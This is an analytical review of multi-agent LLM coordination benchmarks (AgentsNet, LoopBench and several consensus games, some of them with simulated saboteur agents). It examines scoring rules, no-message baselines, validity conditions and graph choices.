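| Vertex cover | Every edge has an end in the set, and no member is superfluous | At least one of any two agents who communicate is a coordinator, and each coordinator has a neighbour who is not | Every edge has a coordinator, and no coordinator has only coordinators as neighbours |

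For all three AgentsNet tasks, the definition, the prompt and the checker agree, though two of the prompts could be misread. In the matching prompt, the requirement that the matching be maximal appears only in the rule for answering "None", so an agent that overlooks this rule may think it can stay unpaired. The vertex-cover prompt refers to agents who "communicate", whereas the definition refers to edges. Agents need not message every neighbour, so a very literal reader could conclude that an unused edge needs no coordinator.

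The caption of the AgentsNet figure that illustrates the tasks describes a different problem from vertex cover. In the caption, the goal is to find a minimal group of coordinators "such that each agent is a neighbor to at least one coordinator". This is close to the definition of a dominating set, in which every agent either belongs to the set or has a neighbour in it. A vertex cover must instead include at least one of the two agents joined by each edge.

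The difference would have reversed the result of the run with Douglas, Stephen, Jeremy and Danielle, who were all neighbours of one another. The run failed because Jeremy, the only coordinator, left three edges uncovered. As a dominating set, however, the answer is correct and minimal, since each of the others has Jeremy as a neighbour. The plan that the agents had abandoned, with three coordinators, is a minimal vertex cover but not a minimal dominating set, because two of the three are superfluous. On this graph, no answer passes both tests. (Read strictly, the caption is more demanding still: Jeremy would also need a coordinator for a neighbour, so it would take two.)

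The agents never saw the caption, so it did not affect the published scores, but it can mislead a reader who wants to know what the agents failed at or a researcher who writes a new checker from it. Rachmut and colleagues' description of how they score vertex cover has a similar problem. They count a selected agent as valid if it is needed to cover an edge, but explain this as meaning that none of its neighbours is in the cover, which describes an independent set. Any cover of a triangle includes at least two neighbours, so no answer could meet that condition. Yet their ordinary code solved every instance, including graphs made up largely of triangles, so the success rates must come from a different rule.

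If the checker's rules differ from the prompt's, agents can follow their instructions and still fail, which makes the scores wrong. The simplest safeguard is to run the checker on every possible answer for a few small graphs and compare the results with those of a separate program written from the definition. Vertex cover has 16 possible sets of answers for four agents and 65,536 for 16 agents, which a computer can check in seconds. In the network where all four agents are neighbours, exactly four sets should pass.

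### Scores on the three tasks

The AgentsNet scores below are strict, so an instance counts as solved only if the agents' answers together form a fully correct solution. Grötschla and colleagues ran each task on 27 graphs with 4, 8 or 16 agents, at least once per graph. The standard errors range from 0.02 to 0.09.

| Model | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
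| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within 0.04 of each other on colouring, which is less than either model's standard error. On vertex cover the gap was 0.33, about four times the standard error of the difference. A benchmark that tested only colouring would have missed this gap. The ranking of tasks by score also varied between models. Seven of the ten models scored lower on colouring than on matching, although colouring has faster algorithms in theory. This may be because two agents can stop negotiating once they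 agree to pair up, whereas an agent's colour can still conflict with a neighbour's until all its neighbours have settled on theirs.

These results are for models available in mid-2025, and there seems to be no published run of the full AgentsNet tasks with a leading model from 2026. Rachmut and colleagues published their results in September 2026 but used Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

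The closest repeat of these tests is in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, which uses one model throughout, networks of 4 to 100 agents, and at least eight rounds for these tasks. On one family of 100-agent graphs, the agents scored 0.98 on colouring, 0.81 on vertex cover and 0.68 on matching. These scores are far higher than the near-zero results that Grötschla and colleagues had at 100 agents, but they probably include credit for partly correct answers, since the newer study scores only leader election and consensus as pass or fail. A colouring with clashes on four of 200 edges is 98 percent correct but gets zero under strict scoring. The score of 0 for matching on 100-agent graphs without crossing edges looks like a copying error, because its token count and running time are exactly the same as those for consensus on those graphs.

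*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) reports a related test that includes models from 2026. When separate copies of one model chose conflicting goals, they had to settle who would take which goal, using shared information and without negotiating. Over 8,511 conflicts, copies of five of the seven models agreed on the first attempt more than 90 percent of the time, and those of the small open model Gemma 4 12B did so 99.0 percent of the time.

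Even such reliability would not be enough for a high strict score on a large network. If each edge of a colouring ended without a clash 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, a 16-agent network with 42 edges would be free of clashes in 66 percent of runs, and a 100-agent network with 294 edges in only 5 percent. AgentsNet is also harder in that its agents start with different information. A good result on shared information is therefore weak evidence of how well the same models would do on AgentsNet.

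### LoopBench: two colours on an odd ring

In AgentsNet's colouring task, an agent can always find a colour that none of its neighbours uses. In LoopBench, Parsaee and colleagues give rings of 3, 5 and 11 agents only two colours, so at least one pair of neighbours must share a colour. They describe runs of 15 steps, with five repeats for each setting, and use two measures.

Proximity measures how close the ring stays to the best possible state, averaged over the run:

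Proximity = 100 × (1 − average of (c_t − c_best) / (c_start − c_best)).

Here c_t is the number of clashes at step t, c_start is the number at the start, and c_best is 1. A ring that never improves on its starting state scores 0. Stability is the percentage of steps in which the number of clashes does not rise.

The comparison includes OpenAI's reasoning model o3, the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano and four coded rules. Under the first "soft" rule, each agent updates its colour with probability 0.3 at every step. Under the second, only agents in a clash update. The other two rules choose colours at random, one more cautiously than the other. The table gives proximity on the three rings first, then stability.

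| Agent | Proximity, 3-ring | Proximity, 5-ring | Proximity, 11-ring | Stability, 3-ring | Stability, 5-ring | Stability, 11-ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 69.9 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 98.7 | 92.0 | 89.0 |
| Soft rule, all agents | 75.0 | 80.0 | 83.2 | 89.3 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| Soft rule, clashing agents only | 67.5 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 89.0 |
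| Cautious random | 67.5 | 72.5 | 62.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 74.0 |
| Random | 68.8 | 54.4 | 50.0 | 86.7 | 85.3 | 66.7 |

On the 3-ring, o3's proximity is hardly better than a random player's. A 3-ring always has either one clash or three, so proximity is the share of recorded states with one clash. The proximity figures for this ring are consistent with 80 recorded states, the number produced by five runs of 15 steps if the starting state is counted. If so, o3's rings had one clash in 58 states and the random player's in 55. The random player's total would typically vary by about four by chance.

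Coin flips do well here because only two of the eight ways to colour three agents give them all the same colour. A ring of three agents flipping coins is therefore in the best state 75 percent of the time, or 70 percent when the starting state is included. On the 5-ring, the expected score for coin flips is 59, slightly above o3's 57.5. o3 has a clear lead over random play in proximity only on the 11-ring, where the expected score for coin flips is 52.

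In stability, o3 scores highest on every ring, tied with GPT-4.1 Nano on the 3-ring. It tends to stay in a good state, while the random player soon leaves one. Stability is meaningful only alongside proximity, because agents that never changed colour would score 100 for stability. GPT-4.1 Nano scored 98.7 on the 3-ring because it was almost always stuck with three clashes, the worst possible state, which cannot get worse.

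The averages also don't show how often o3 succeeded. Its 22 poor states on the 3-ring could mean that all five runs took about four steps to settle, or that one run never settled and the other four settled almost at once. The final number of clashes in each run would show which happened. The run lengths also need checking. Most stability figures for the 11-ring, such as 99.0 and 74.0, fit five runs of 20 steps but not five runs of 15, while the random player's 66.7 fits runs of 15.

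A stronger coded rule would have been a harder test. Flin, Raevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *2-Coloring Cycles in One Round*, study how few clashes agents on a ring can achieve after a single exchange with their neighbours. Random colours leave half of the edges in a clash. If every agent that has the same colour as both its neighbours then switches, only a quarter remain on average, on any ring of at least four agents. The best possible one-round rule does only slightly better, at about 0.24. (GPT-5.2 did most of the work on the proof, and a proof checker has confirmed it.)

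Agents in LoopBench could follow the simpler rule by flipping a coin once, correcting once and then keeping their colours. The correction never creates a new clash, so stability would be 100. On the 11-ring, the rule leaves 2.75 clashes on average. Over 20 steps, this gives an expected proximity of about 77, so the rule would beat o3 on both measures without memory or names. Parsaee and colleagues left out deterministic rules, arguing that they fail on symmetric rings, but their agents have numbers, so the rings are not fully symmetric. If the numbers run in order around the ring, each agent could pick its colour by whether its number is odd or even, which would leave exactly one clash from the first step.

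### Whether o3 showed "meta-cognitive" reasoning

Parsaee and colleagues interpret o3's escape from the loop as meta-cognitive reasoning, which they define as adopting strategies that go beyond immediate local optimisation. Their main evidence comes from the agents' notes. The o3 agents began with a greedy rule of preferring colours their neighbours were not using. Later they wrote that an agent in a clash should wait a turn before switching and keep track of how well each colour had worked. In one run on the 5-ring, three agents had adopted some form of waiting by the third step. They held their colours while the other two switched, and one step later only one clash remained.

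The notes seem to have had some effect on behaviour. Parsaee and colleagues copied the final notes from a successful o3 run into the first prompt of o3-mini, a smaller model that had always failed on the 3-ring. With these notes, o3-mini escaped the loop in two of three trials. However, they ran only three trials and did not compare the results with those from notes of similar length that contained no useful strategy.

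Waiting, however, does not break symmetry by itself. If all five agents wait one turn and then switch, they still move together. The agents in the ring stopped moving together because some waited while others did not, and that difference could have come from random sampling when the models wrote their replies. The soft rule achieves the same effect with a fixed probability of 0.3. It would also count as meta-cognitive under the definition, because it goes beyond immediate local optimisation, although it is only a weighted random choice. A more modest description is that o3 switched less readily after repeated clashes, and that the smaller models did not learn to do so.

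It is also unclear whether o3 invented its strategies. The published prompt template includes an example reply that contains versions of all three: preferring colours that neighbours are not using, tracking each colour's past success, and waiting a turn before switching. The template does not specify whether the example was part of the prompt or only an illustration for readers. If the agents saw it, they selected and applied strategies they had been given. A rerun without the example would settle the question, and a second rerun without private notes would show how much the notes contribute.

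The small extra trial with newer models offers better evidence in one case, that of GPT-5.1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all reached a single clash on the 3-ring within 20 steps, but coin flips would almost always do the same. GPT-5.1's rule that the agent with the smallest number switches does not depend on luck, because exactly one agent moves when all three have the same colour. The model may have recalled this standard technique from its training data, and the trial was too small to show how reliably its agents find and follow the rule.

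## Choosing tasks in which the whole network must agree

In leader election and consensus, agents at opposite ends of the network must coordinate their answers, whereas in a colouring task they can choose their colours independently. The whole network fails if two agents both claim to be the leader, or if one answers 0 and another answers 1 in a consensus task. These tasks may test whether information crosses the entire network, depending on what the agents know at the start and which answers the checker accepts.

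### Leader election

In AgentsNet's leader election task, exactly one agent must answer "Yes" and all the others "No". Theorists call this implicit leader election, because the other agents need not know who the leader is. In the explicit version, every agent must also know the leader's name. Kutten, Pandurangan and colleagues (2012), in *Sublinear Bounds for Randomized Leader Election*, point out that the leader can turn an implicit solution into an explicit one by announcing itself, which takes on the order of D more rounds, where D is the network's diameter.

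A simple method solves both versions. In every round, each agent passes on the alphabetically first name it has seen so far, including its own. After D rounds, the alphabetically first name in the network has reached every agent, and the agent with that name answers "Yes".

No method is much faster in general. *Singularly Optimal Randomized Leader Election* (2020) states that even randomised algorithms need at least order D rounds. A ring shows why this holds for agents that follow a fixed program. Suppose a program elects a leader in so few rounds that each agent receives information from less than half of the ring. If it runs on two rings of the same size whose agents have entirely different names, each ring elects one leader, whose "Yes" depends only on the agents nearby. Now suppose the program runs on a third ring, made by joining the half of each ring around its leader. Both leaders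 receive exactly the messages they received before, so both answer "Yes" and the program elects two leaders.

The argument works only if the agents cannot predict one another's names. If they all know that their names are the numbers 0 to n − 1, as Silo-Bench agents do, agent 0 can answer "Yes" and the rest "No" without exchanging messages. AgentsNet gives its agents first names, which prevents this shortcut on most graphs but not all.

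### Consensus and the validity condition

In a consensus task, each agent starts with a value, and all of them must settle on one. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *On the Validity of Consensus*, list two requirements that every version shares. Agreement means that no two honest agents decide on different values, and termination means that every honest agent eventually decides. A useless program meets both: every agent ignores its starting value and decides on a number fixed in advance. Theorists exclude this program with a third requirement, the validity condition, which ties the decision to the starting values. There are several versions:

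- Weak validity: if all agents are honest and start with the same value, they must decide on that value.
- Strong validity: if all honest agents start with the same value, they must decide on it, even if saboteurs are present.
- Correct-proposal validity: the agents must decide on a value that some honest agent started with.

Strong and correct-proposal validity are equivalent when the only possible values are 0 and 1, but they differ when there are more. For example, two honest agents that start with 10 and 20 could agree on 15 under strong validity, but not under correct-proposal validity.

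Any of these conditions requires information to travel through the network. Suppose the five agents P, Q, R, S and T from the earlier example all start with 0, so they must decide on 0. If their starting values are then changed to 1, one agent at a time, they must decide on 1 once all five start with 1. At some step, therefore, changing a single agent's starting value switches the whole group's decision. Information about that value must reach every agent, including the one farthest from its source, which in any graph is at least D/2 steps away.

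In the example, D is 3, so the agents need at least two rounds. Two are enough if they know the graph in advance and agree to adopt Q's value, because Q is within two steps of everyone. Agents that don't know the graph can pass on the lowest value they have received, which takes D rounds. In both cases the number of rounds grows with the diameter, though the agents would need none without a validity condition.

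### AgentsNet's consensus task has no starting values

AgentsNet's consensus prompt gives each agent the goal "to agree on a single value with the other agents" and lists the possible values as 0 and 1. No part of the system prompt gives the agent a starting value, and the task description is the same for every agent. The example command in the code's instructions also has no setting for starting values. A designer can check a particular copy of the code by printing the prompts of two agents in one consensus run, which should differ only in the names.

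The checker adds up the final answers and accepts a total of 0 or n, so agents that always answer 0 pass every instance without exchanging a message. The task does not require even non-triviality, a very weak condition that *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* uses for lower bounds. Non-triviality means that a program must be able to produce different outputs in at least two runs without failures. The bound of order D rounds that Grötschla and colleagues give for consensus therefore does not apply to their version of the task.

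The shortcut helps only if the agents use it. Nothing in the prompt singles out 0, and an agent cannot be sure that the others will choose it. But the agents are copies of one model and read nearly the same text, so they may well share a preference.

### What agents can score without messages

A no-message baseline is the score that agents could reach without communicating. For AgentsNet's consensus task it is 1.00.

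For leader election, suppose each agent answers "Yes" with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of exactly one "Yes" is n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1). Its derivative is n(1 − p)^(n−2)(1 − np), which is zero at p = 1/n, where the chance is highest:

(1 − 1/n)^(n−1).

If each of n agents answers "Yes" with probability 1/n, the probability that exactly one does is 0.42 for 4 agents, 0.39 for 8 and 0.38 for 16, and it approaches 1/e, about 0.37, as the network grows. The average over AgentsNet's three sizes is 0.40. An agent can follow this rule without a random number by answering "Yes" only if its name falls in the first 1/n of a long alphabetical list of names.

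The table compares these baselines with the AgentsNet scores, which are the share of instances solved, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model or rule | Leader election | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.99 (0.01) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.96 (0.03) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| o4-mini | 0.92 (0.03) | 0.92 (0.04) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 (0.06) | 0.99 (0.01) |
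| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.86 (0.05) | 0.99 (0.01) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.69 (0.05) | 0.85 (0.04) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 (0.06) | 0.85 (0.04) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.38 (0.06) | 0.67 (0.05) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.19 (0.03) | 0.69 (0.05) |
| Best independent rule, no messages | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Fair coin flips | 0.09 | 0.04 |

In leader election, four models scored above 0.9, far more than the independent rule achieves. Llama 4 Scout's average of 0.38 matches the rule, so it is no evidence that its agents coordinated. A breakdown by network size could help show whether they did, because agents that answer "Yes" at random with probability 1/n do almost equally well at every size, whereas agents that coordinate only in small networks would score high with 4 agents and low with 16. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored less than half as much as the rule, though twice as much as coin flips. Its failed networks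 had either no leader or several, but the scores do not distinguish between these failures.

On some graphs, agents can beat 0.40 without messages because they know their neighbours' names. They can follow the rule "answer Yes if your name comes before all your neighbours' names". This always works if all agents are neighbours, as in the run with Douglas, Stephen, Jeremy and Danielle, where each can see that Danielle comes first in the alphabet. On a ring of four, the rule works two times in three. The agent with the first name answers "Yes" and its two neighbours answer "No", but there is a one in three chance that the agent opposite also answers "Yes", because its name comes before both of theirs. Kutten and colleagues proved that fully connected agents need on the order of √n messages to beat 1/e by any fixed margin, but their theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that an agent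 does not know who is at the other end of an edge.

Asking for the leader's name in the final question would make the test much harder to pass without exchanging messages, and would need no extra model calls. In the five-agent example, P starts with only the names P and Q, and T with only S and T. They have no name in common, so they cannot give the same answer without messages. The no-message baseline is therefore zero on any graph with a diameter of 3 or more.

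Agents that ignore one another could produce even the lower consensus scores. If each agent independently answered 0 with probability 0.96, all of them would agree in 85 percent of 4-agent networks, 72 percent of 8-agent networks and 52 percent of 16-agent networks. The average across the three sizes is 0.70, about what Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout scored. With a probability of 0.98, the average is 0.83, close to the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, but a network of 100 agents would agree only 13 percent of the time. A steep fall in consensus scores as networks grow therefore does not necessarily mean that information failed to cross them.

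The consensus task also inflates the overall AgentsNet score, which is the plain average of the five task scores. Without consensus, GPT-4.1 mini's overall score falls from 0.45 to 0.31 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.80 to 0.75, so including the task narrows the gap between weak and strong models.

### How often copies of one model agree without negotiating

The AgentsNet scores cannot show that copies of one model settled on the same value unprompted, though this is plausible. Better evidence comes from *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, the study in which agents settle conflicts over goals. On each of 100 maps, two to six simulated robots must reach different goals as quickly as possible. Each robot's agent ranks the goals, and the agents exchange their rankings once. If several agents compete for the same goal, each names the robot that should have it, without further discussion.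 They succeed if they all name the same robot.

One of the study's examples has two robots, R1 and R2, and two goals, G and H. R1 is 3 steps from G and 5 from H, while R2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. If R1 takes G, R2 needs 8 steps to reach H, but if R2 takes G, both robots arrive within 5 steps. The agents should therefore both name R2, although R1 is closer to G.

The two Gemma 4 models agreed at the first attempt in 96.6 and 99.0 percent of conflicts. The lowest rates were 70.7 percent for Llama 3.2 3B and 60.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Because 82 percent of conflicts involved only two robots, coin flips would have produced agreement nearly half the time. Llama 3.1 8B did only a little better than that.

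The conditions favoured agreement. All agents in a conflict received the same distances and payoffs, and their prompts differed only in which robot was answering. The models also ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output. Two copies of a model should therefore usually give the same answer, whether or not they reason about each other. A rule that always gives the goal to the lowest-numbered robot would guarantee agreement without any model calls. However, with all seven models, the last robot arrived sooner on average than under that rule. With Gemma 4 12B, it arrived after 13.8 steps on average, compared with 14.1 under the rule and 13.2 under the best possible assignment.

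A high consensus score on AgentsNet requires little consistency. Two agents that each make the usual choice 99.5 percent of the time, independently, agree in 99 percent of cases, and sixteen such agents would all agree in 92 percent. The comparison is loose, because a robot's agent has a reason to prefer one answer, while an AgentsNet agent choosing between 0 and 1 can rely only on habit. Running the AgentsNet consensus task with no message rounds would show how often agents agree without communicating, and it would take only one call per agent.

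### Making consensus depend on messages

Giving each agent a random starting value of 0 or 1 and adding a validity condition would barely change the task. Answering 0 would then be wrong only if every agent started with 1, which happens in 6 percent of 4-agent networks and almost never with 16 agents. Using only networks in which all agents start with the same value wouldn't help either, because each agent could just repeat its value.

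A mixture of starting values works better. Suppose all agents start with 0 in a third of the instances, all start with 1 in another third, and the values are mixed in the rest. Agents that always answer 0 fail when everyone starts with 1. To pass both kinds of unanimous instance without messages, every agent must repeat its own value, but then the agents disagree when the starting values are mixed. No rule without messages therefore passes all three kinds, and the no-message baseline is two thirds.

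A larger range of values lowers it further. In the game that Berdoz and colleagues designed for *Can AI Agents Agree?*, the group must settle on one of its members' starting numbers, which range from 0 to 50. Agents that all propose 25 and vote to stop succeed only if somebody happened to start with 25. With 51 equally likely whole numbers, the chance is

1 − (50/51)^n,

or 8 percent for 4 agents, 15 percent for 8 and 27 percent for 16.

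### Agreeing on one of the starting values

A run of this game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds if that vote never succeeds. A run that ends by vote counts as valid consensus if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it, and as invalid consensus otherwise. A run that reaches the round limit counts as no consensus.

The 600 runs without saboteurs covered two models, two prompts and groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents.

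| Runs without saboteurs | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt with warning | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt without warning | 75.4% |
| 4 agents, both models | 46.6% |
| 16 agents, both models | 33.3% |

Model size had the largest effect. Qwen3-8B did no better than agents that always propose 25, a strategy that would succeed in 16 percent of runs on average over the three group sizes. Its agents may have played differently, but the score alone does not show that they used one another's messages productively.

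The success rate also falls more steeply with group size once the baseline is subtracted. A larger group is more likely to include an agent that started with 25, so the baseline rises as the measured success rate falls. The success rate is 39 percentage points above the baseline for 4 agents, but only 6 points above it for 16.

The number of runs behind each figure is unclear. Berdoz and colleagues describe 25 runs per configuration, but two models, three group sizes and two prompts make 12 configurations, or 300 runs. Either each configuration had 50 runs, or the researchers also varied something else. The uncertainty in the percentages depends on which explanation is correct.

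Nearly all failures were timeouts. Agents could hold the same number and still time out, because they also had to recognise that they agreed and vote to stop. *What is Consensus?* (Nayak and Abraham, 2019) gives the standard definition, in which an agent decides when it irrevocably outputs a value. Here no agent can do that alone, because its number can change until enough others vote to stop. Agents vote on whether the group has reached "a valid initial value", and an agent may vote to continue because it no longer knows whether anyone started with the current number. Counting the timed-out runs in which all proposals matched in some round would separate trouble in agreeing from trouble in stopping. The saved transcripts include the proposals, so this count would need no new model calls.

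### Adding saboteurs

In distributed computing theory, a Byzantine agent is one that may behave in any way. In a second experiment, Berdoz and colleagues added one to four Byzantine saboteurs to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran each combination 25 times. The saboteurs had no starting number and could broadcast any number, give false reasons, abstain or vote as they liked.

Even one saboteur sharply reduced the rate of valid consensus. Invalid consensus remained rare, and most failed runs timed out. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that the saboteurs mainly kept groups from finishing, a failure of liveness, and seldom led them to a corrupted value.

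The number of rounds was not the obstacle. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* shows that f + 1 rounds are enough, and sometimes necessary, when up to f agents may crash, and *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* gives the same minimum for Byzantine agents. With four saboteurs, agreement therefore requires at least five rounds, and the agents had 50.

The voting rule explains some of the timeouts, though not the damage from a single saboteur. Stopping requires votes from two thirds of all agents, including the saboteurs, who are told that voting to continue is usually the best choice. With eight honest agents and one saboteur, six agents must vote to stop, the same number as with no saboteurs. With three or four saboteurs, eight must vote to stop, so a single hesitant honest agent can block the vote.

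The finding that corrupted values were rare also depends on the saboteurs' goal. Their prompt told them to prevent the honest agents from ending up with the same number. A saboteur with a different goal could pretend to be honest and announce a made-up starting number. If all the announced numbers differ, even one saboteur makes correct-proposal validity impossible to guarantee in this game. Whichever number the group chooses, only one agent announced it, and that agent could be the saboteur. A designer who wants a standard that a perfect group could always meet should use strong validity when saboteurs are present, or draw the starting numbers from a much smaller range.

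### Filtering out extreme proposals

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* describes a similar game with an easier standard. Fifteen honest agents, all copies of the small model Llama 3.2 3B, start with numbers from 0 to 50 and exchange proposals for a fixed number of rounds, without a vote. A run counts as "valid consensus" if all honest agents hold the same number at the end, whether or not any agent started with it. Honest agents that always answered 25 would therefore score 100 percent against any number of saboteurs.

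In theory, a suitable algorithm can guarantee exact agreement on a complete network, where every agent is connected to every other, if there are at least 3B + 1 agents in total, including B saboteurs. With 15 honest agents, this allows up to seven saboteurs. The prompted agents often failed with far fewer.

The study then added a filter in ordinary code. Before an agent reads the proposals, the program sorts them and removes the f lowest and the f highest, where f is normally the number of saboteurs. Suppose the proposals are

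2, 18, 20, 21, 23, 25, 48,

and f is 1. The program removes 2 and 48, so the agent sees numbers between 18 and 25. If there are at most f saboteurs, every remaining number lies within the range of the honest proposals. A number above that range could remain only if the f numbers removed from the top were at least as high. That would make f + 1 proposals above every honest one, and so f + 1 saboteurs.

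However, the filter removes the lowest and highest proposals whether or not they came from saboteurs. If the saboteur who proposed 48 had proposed 24 instead, the filter would have removed 2 and an honest agent's 25, and passed 24 to the agent with the remaining proposals.

With the filter, agreement on the complete network rose to about 100 percent and stayed there even with more than seven saboteurs. The theoretical limit applies to the worst possible saboteurs, but these did not know about the filter and had instructions to push towards the extremes, where it removes their proposals.

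The main comparison used 30 trials for each number of saboteurs, while the follow-up tests used only 10. The table shows the follow-up test that varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

| Temperature | Saboteurs | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
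| 0.7 | 4 | 0% | 90% |

The benefit of the filter is too large to be due to chance in ten trials, but the smaller differences are unreliable. For example, at temperature 0.5, the unfiltered agents did better with four saboteurs than with two. In another follow-up, which varied the number of rounds, the success rate with two saboteurs was 40 percent after 10 rounds, 70 percent after 20 and 20 percent after 30, so it is unclear whether more rounds help.

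One test with no saboteurs suggests how the filter works. The researchers still set f to 6, and agreement rose from 60 to 100 percent. Removing twelve of about fifteen proposals leaves each agent with two or three numbers from the middle of the list. The agent then has little room for error, so the code has done most of the coordinating. The result is useful for building reliable systems, but it is little evidence that the model itself can resist saboteurs.

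The study also tested a network in which agents were not all connected to one another, and each filtered only its neighbours' proposals. The theory for this case requires enough connections between groups. If any B agents are set aside as possible saboteurs and any two separate groups are chosen from the rest, at least one group must contain an agent with B + 1 or more neighbours outside its group, not counting the B set aside. Otherwise, the filters could hide all outside proposals from both groups, and each could settle on its own number. The researchers checked every possible division by computer and found that their graph met this condition for up to four saboteurs. Within that limit, the agents agreed most of the time even without the filter, so it added little.

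### What "consensus" means in each design

The word refers to a different achievement in each of these studies. The fourth column of the table gives the success rate that honest agents can reach by following the best fixed rule and ignoring all messages.

| Design | What agents start with | What counts as success | Rate without using messages | Measured rate without saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
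| AgentsNet | No values | All give the same answer, 0 or 1 | 100% | 67–100%, depending on the model |
| *Can AI Agents Agree?* | A private number each | All hold one of the starting numbers, and two thirds vote to stop | 8–27%, depending on group size | 41.6% |
| *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* | A private number each | All hold the same number after the last round | 100% | 60–90% without the filter |
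| Goal assignment | The same distances and payoffs | All name the same robot | 100% | 61–99%, depending on the model |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's AgentsNet score of 0.99 is compatible with Qwen3-8B's rate of 15.8 percent in the game with starting numbers, because both the models and the tasks differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much stronger model. Agents can also pass the AgentsNet task by relying on a shared habit, while the game also requires them to find an allowed number, remember that it is allowed and vote to stop.

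The success of Llama 3.2 3B is more surprising, because it is smaller than both Qwen3 models but reached agreement in 60 to 90 percent of runs without saboteurs or a filter. Dropping the validity condition probably explains little of the difference, since the Qwen3 groups mostly timed out and seldom settled on a forbidden number. The lack of a vote is a more likely reason. Telling the Llama agents to move towards where most of the other proposals lay may also have helped, although the Qwen3 agents received similar advice in each round. Running one model under both sets of rules, and changing the vote, the validity condition and the prompt one at a time, would show how much each contributes.

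## Choosing graphs and the number of rounds

The number of rounds limits how far information can travel before the agents answer. How far it has to travel depends on the graph, so a designer has to choose the two together. A number of rounds that is more than enough for one graph can be too small for another.

### Three families of random graphs

Grötschla and colleagues chose three families of random graphs because each resembles a kind of network found outside the laboratory.

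Small-world graphs represent social, biological and communication networks, in which most links are local but any two members are only a few steps apart. The program uses the Watts and Strogatz model, which places the agents in a ring and joins each to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours. Then, as RELISON's *Graph generation algorithms* describes, it reconnects each edge at random with a given probability. Reconnecting a few edges shortens paths a great deal because the new edges can link distant parts of the ring. Runestone Academy's *The WS Experiment* points out that clustering, the tendency of an agent's neighbours to be neighbours of each other, falls much more slowly than path length.

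Preferential-attachment graphs, also called scale-free graphs, represent the internet, citation networks and organisational hierarchies. The program starts with a few agents and adds the rest one at a time, connecting each new agent to a fixed number of existing ones. The chance of connecting to a particular agent is proportional to its degree, the number of neighbours it already has. Agents with many neighbours therefore gain new ones faster, and a few become hubs.

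Delaunay graphs represent geographic, wireless and sensor networks, where agents communicate with nearby agents. The program places one point per agent at random on a plane and joins three points into a triangle whenever the circle through them contains no other point. No two edges cross, and few agents have many neighbours.

Each generator's settings matter as much as the choice of graph family. Grötschla and colleagues' paper describes the three models but not their settings. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), which reuses the AgentsNet colouring task, connects each new agent to two existing ones in its preferential-attachment graphs. Its small-world graphs have about four neighbours per agent and a reconnection probability of 0.3.

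Switching from one graph family to another changes several properties at once. *Network characteristics emerging from agent interactions in balanced distributed system* lists some of them for much larger graphs. The table shows the sparsest graph of each of three types. The random Euclidean graph, like a Delaunay graph, joins nearby points.

| Graph type | Diameter | Maximum degree | Clustering |
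|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential attachment | 5 | 95 | 0.03 |
| Small-world | 9 | 12 | 0.48 |
| Random Euclidean | 36 | 19 | 0.60 |

If agents did worse on the Euclidean graph than on the preferential-attachment graph, the cause could be the longer paths, the missing hubs or the higher clustering. Comparing graph families shows whether a result holds on different kinds of network, but it can't explain why results differ between them.

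### The 27 graphs and their round budgets

The main AgentsNet set has 27 graphs, three from each family at each of the three sizes (4, 8 and 16 agents). The round budget for leader election and consensus is 2D + 1, where D is the graph's diameter. For the other three tasks, it is 4, 5 or 6, depending only on the number of agents.

Grötschla and colleagues say they use 2D + 1 rounds so that each pair of agents can exchange messages at least once. In the five-agent example, a question from P to T and its reply take six rounds, so the budget would be seven.

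The extra round may make up for the last batch of messages, which the published pseudocode suggests the program never delivers. If so, agents have only 2D useful rounds, exactly enough for a question to cross the network and a reply to return. Either way, the limit is generous for agents that already have a method. In leader election, passing on the alphabetically first name takes D rounds, which leaves about D rounds for agreeing on that method.

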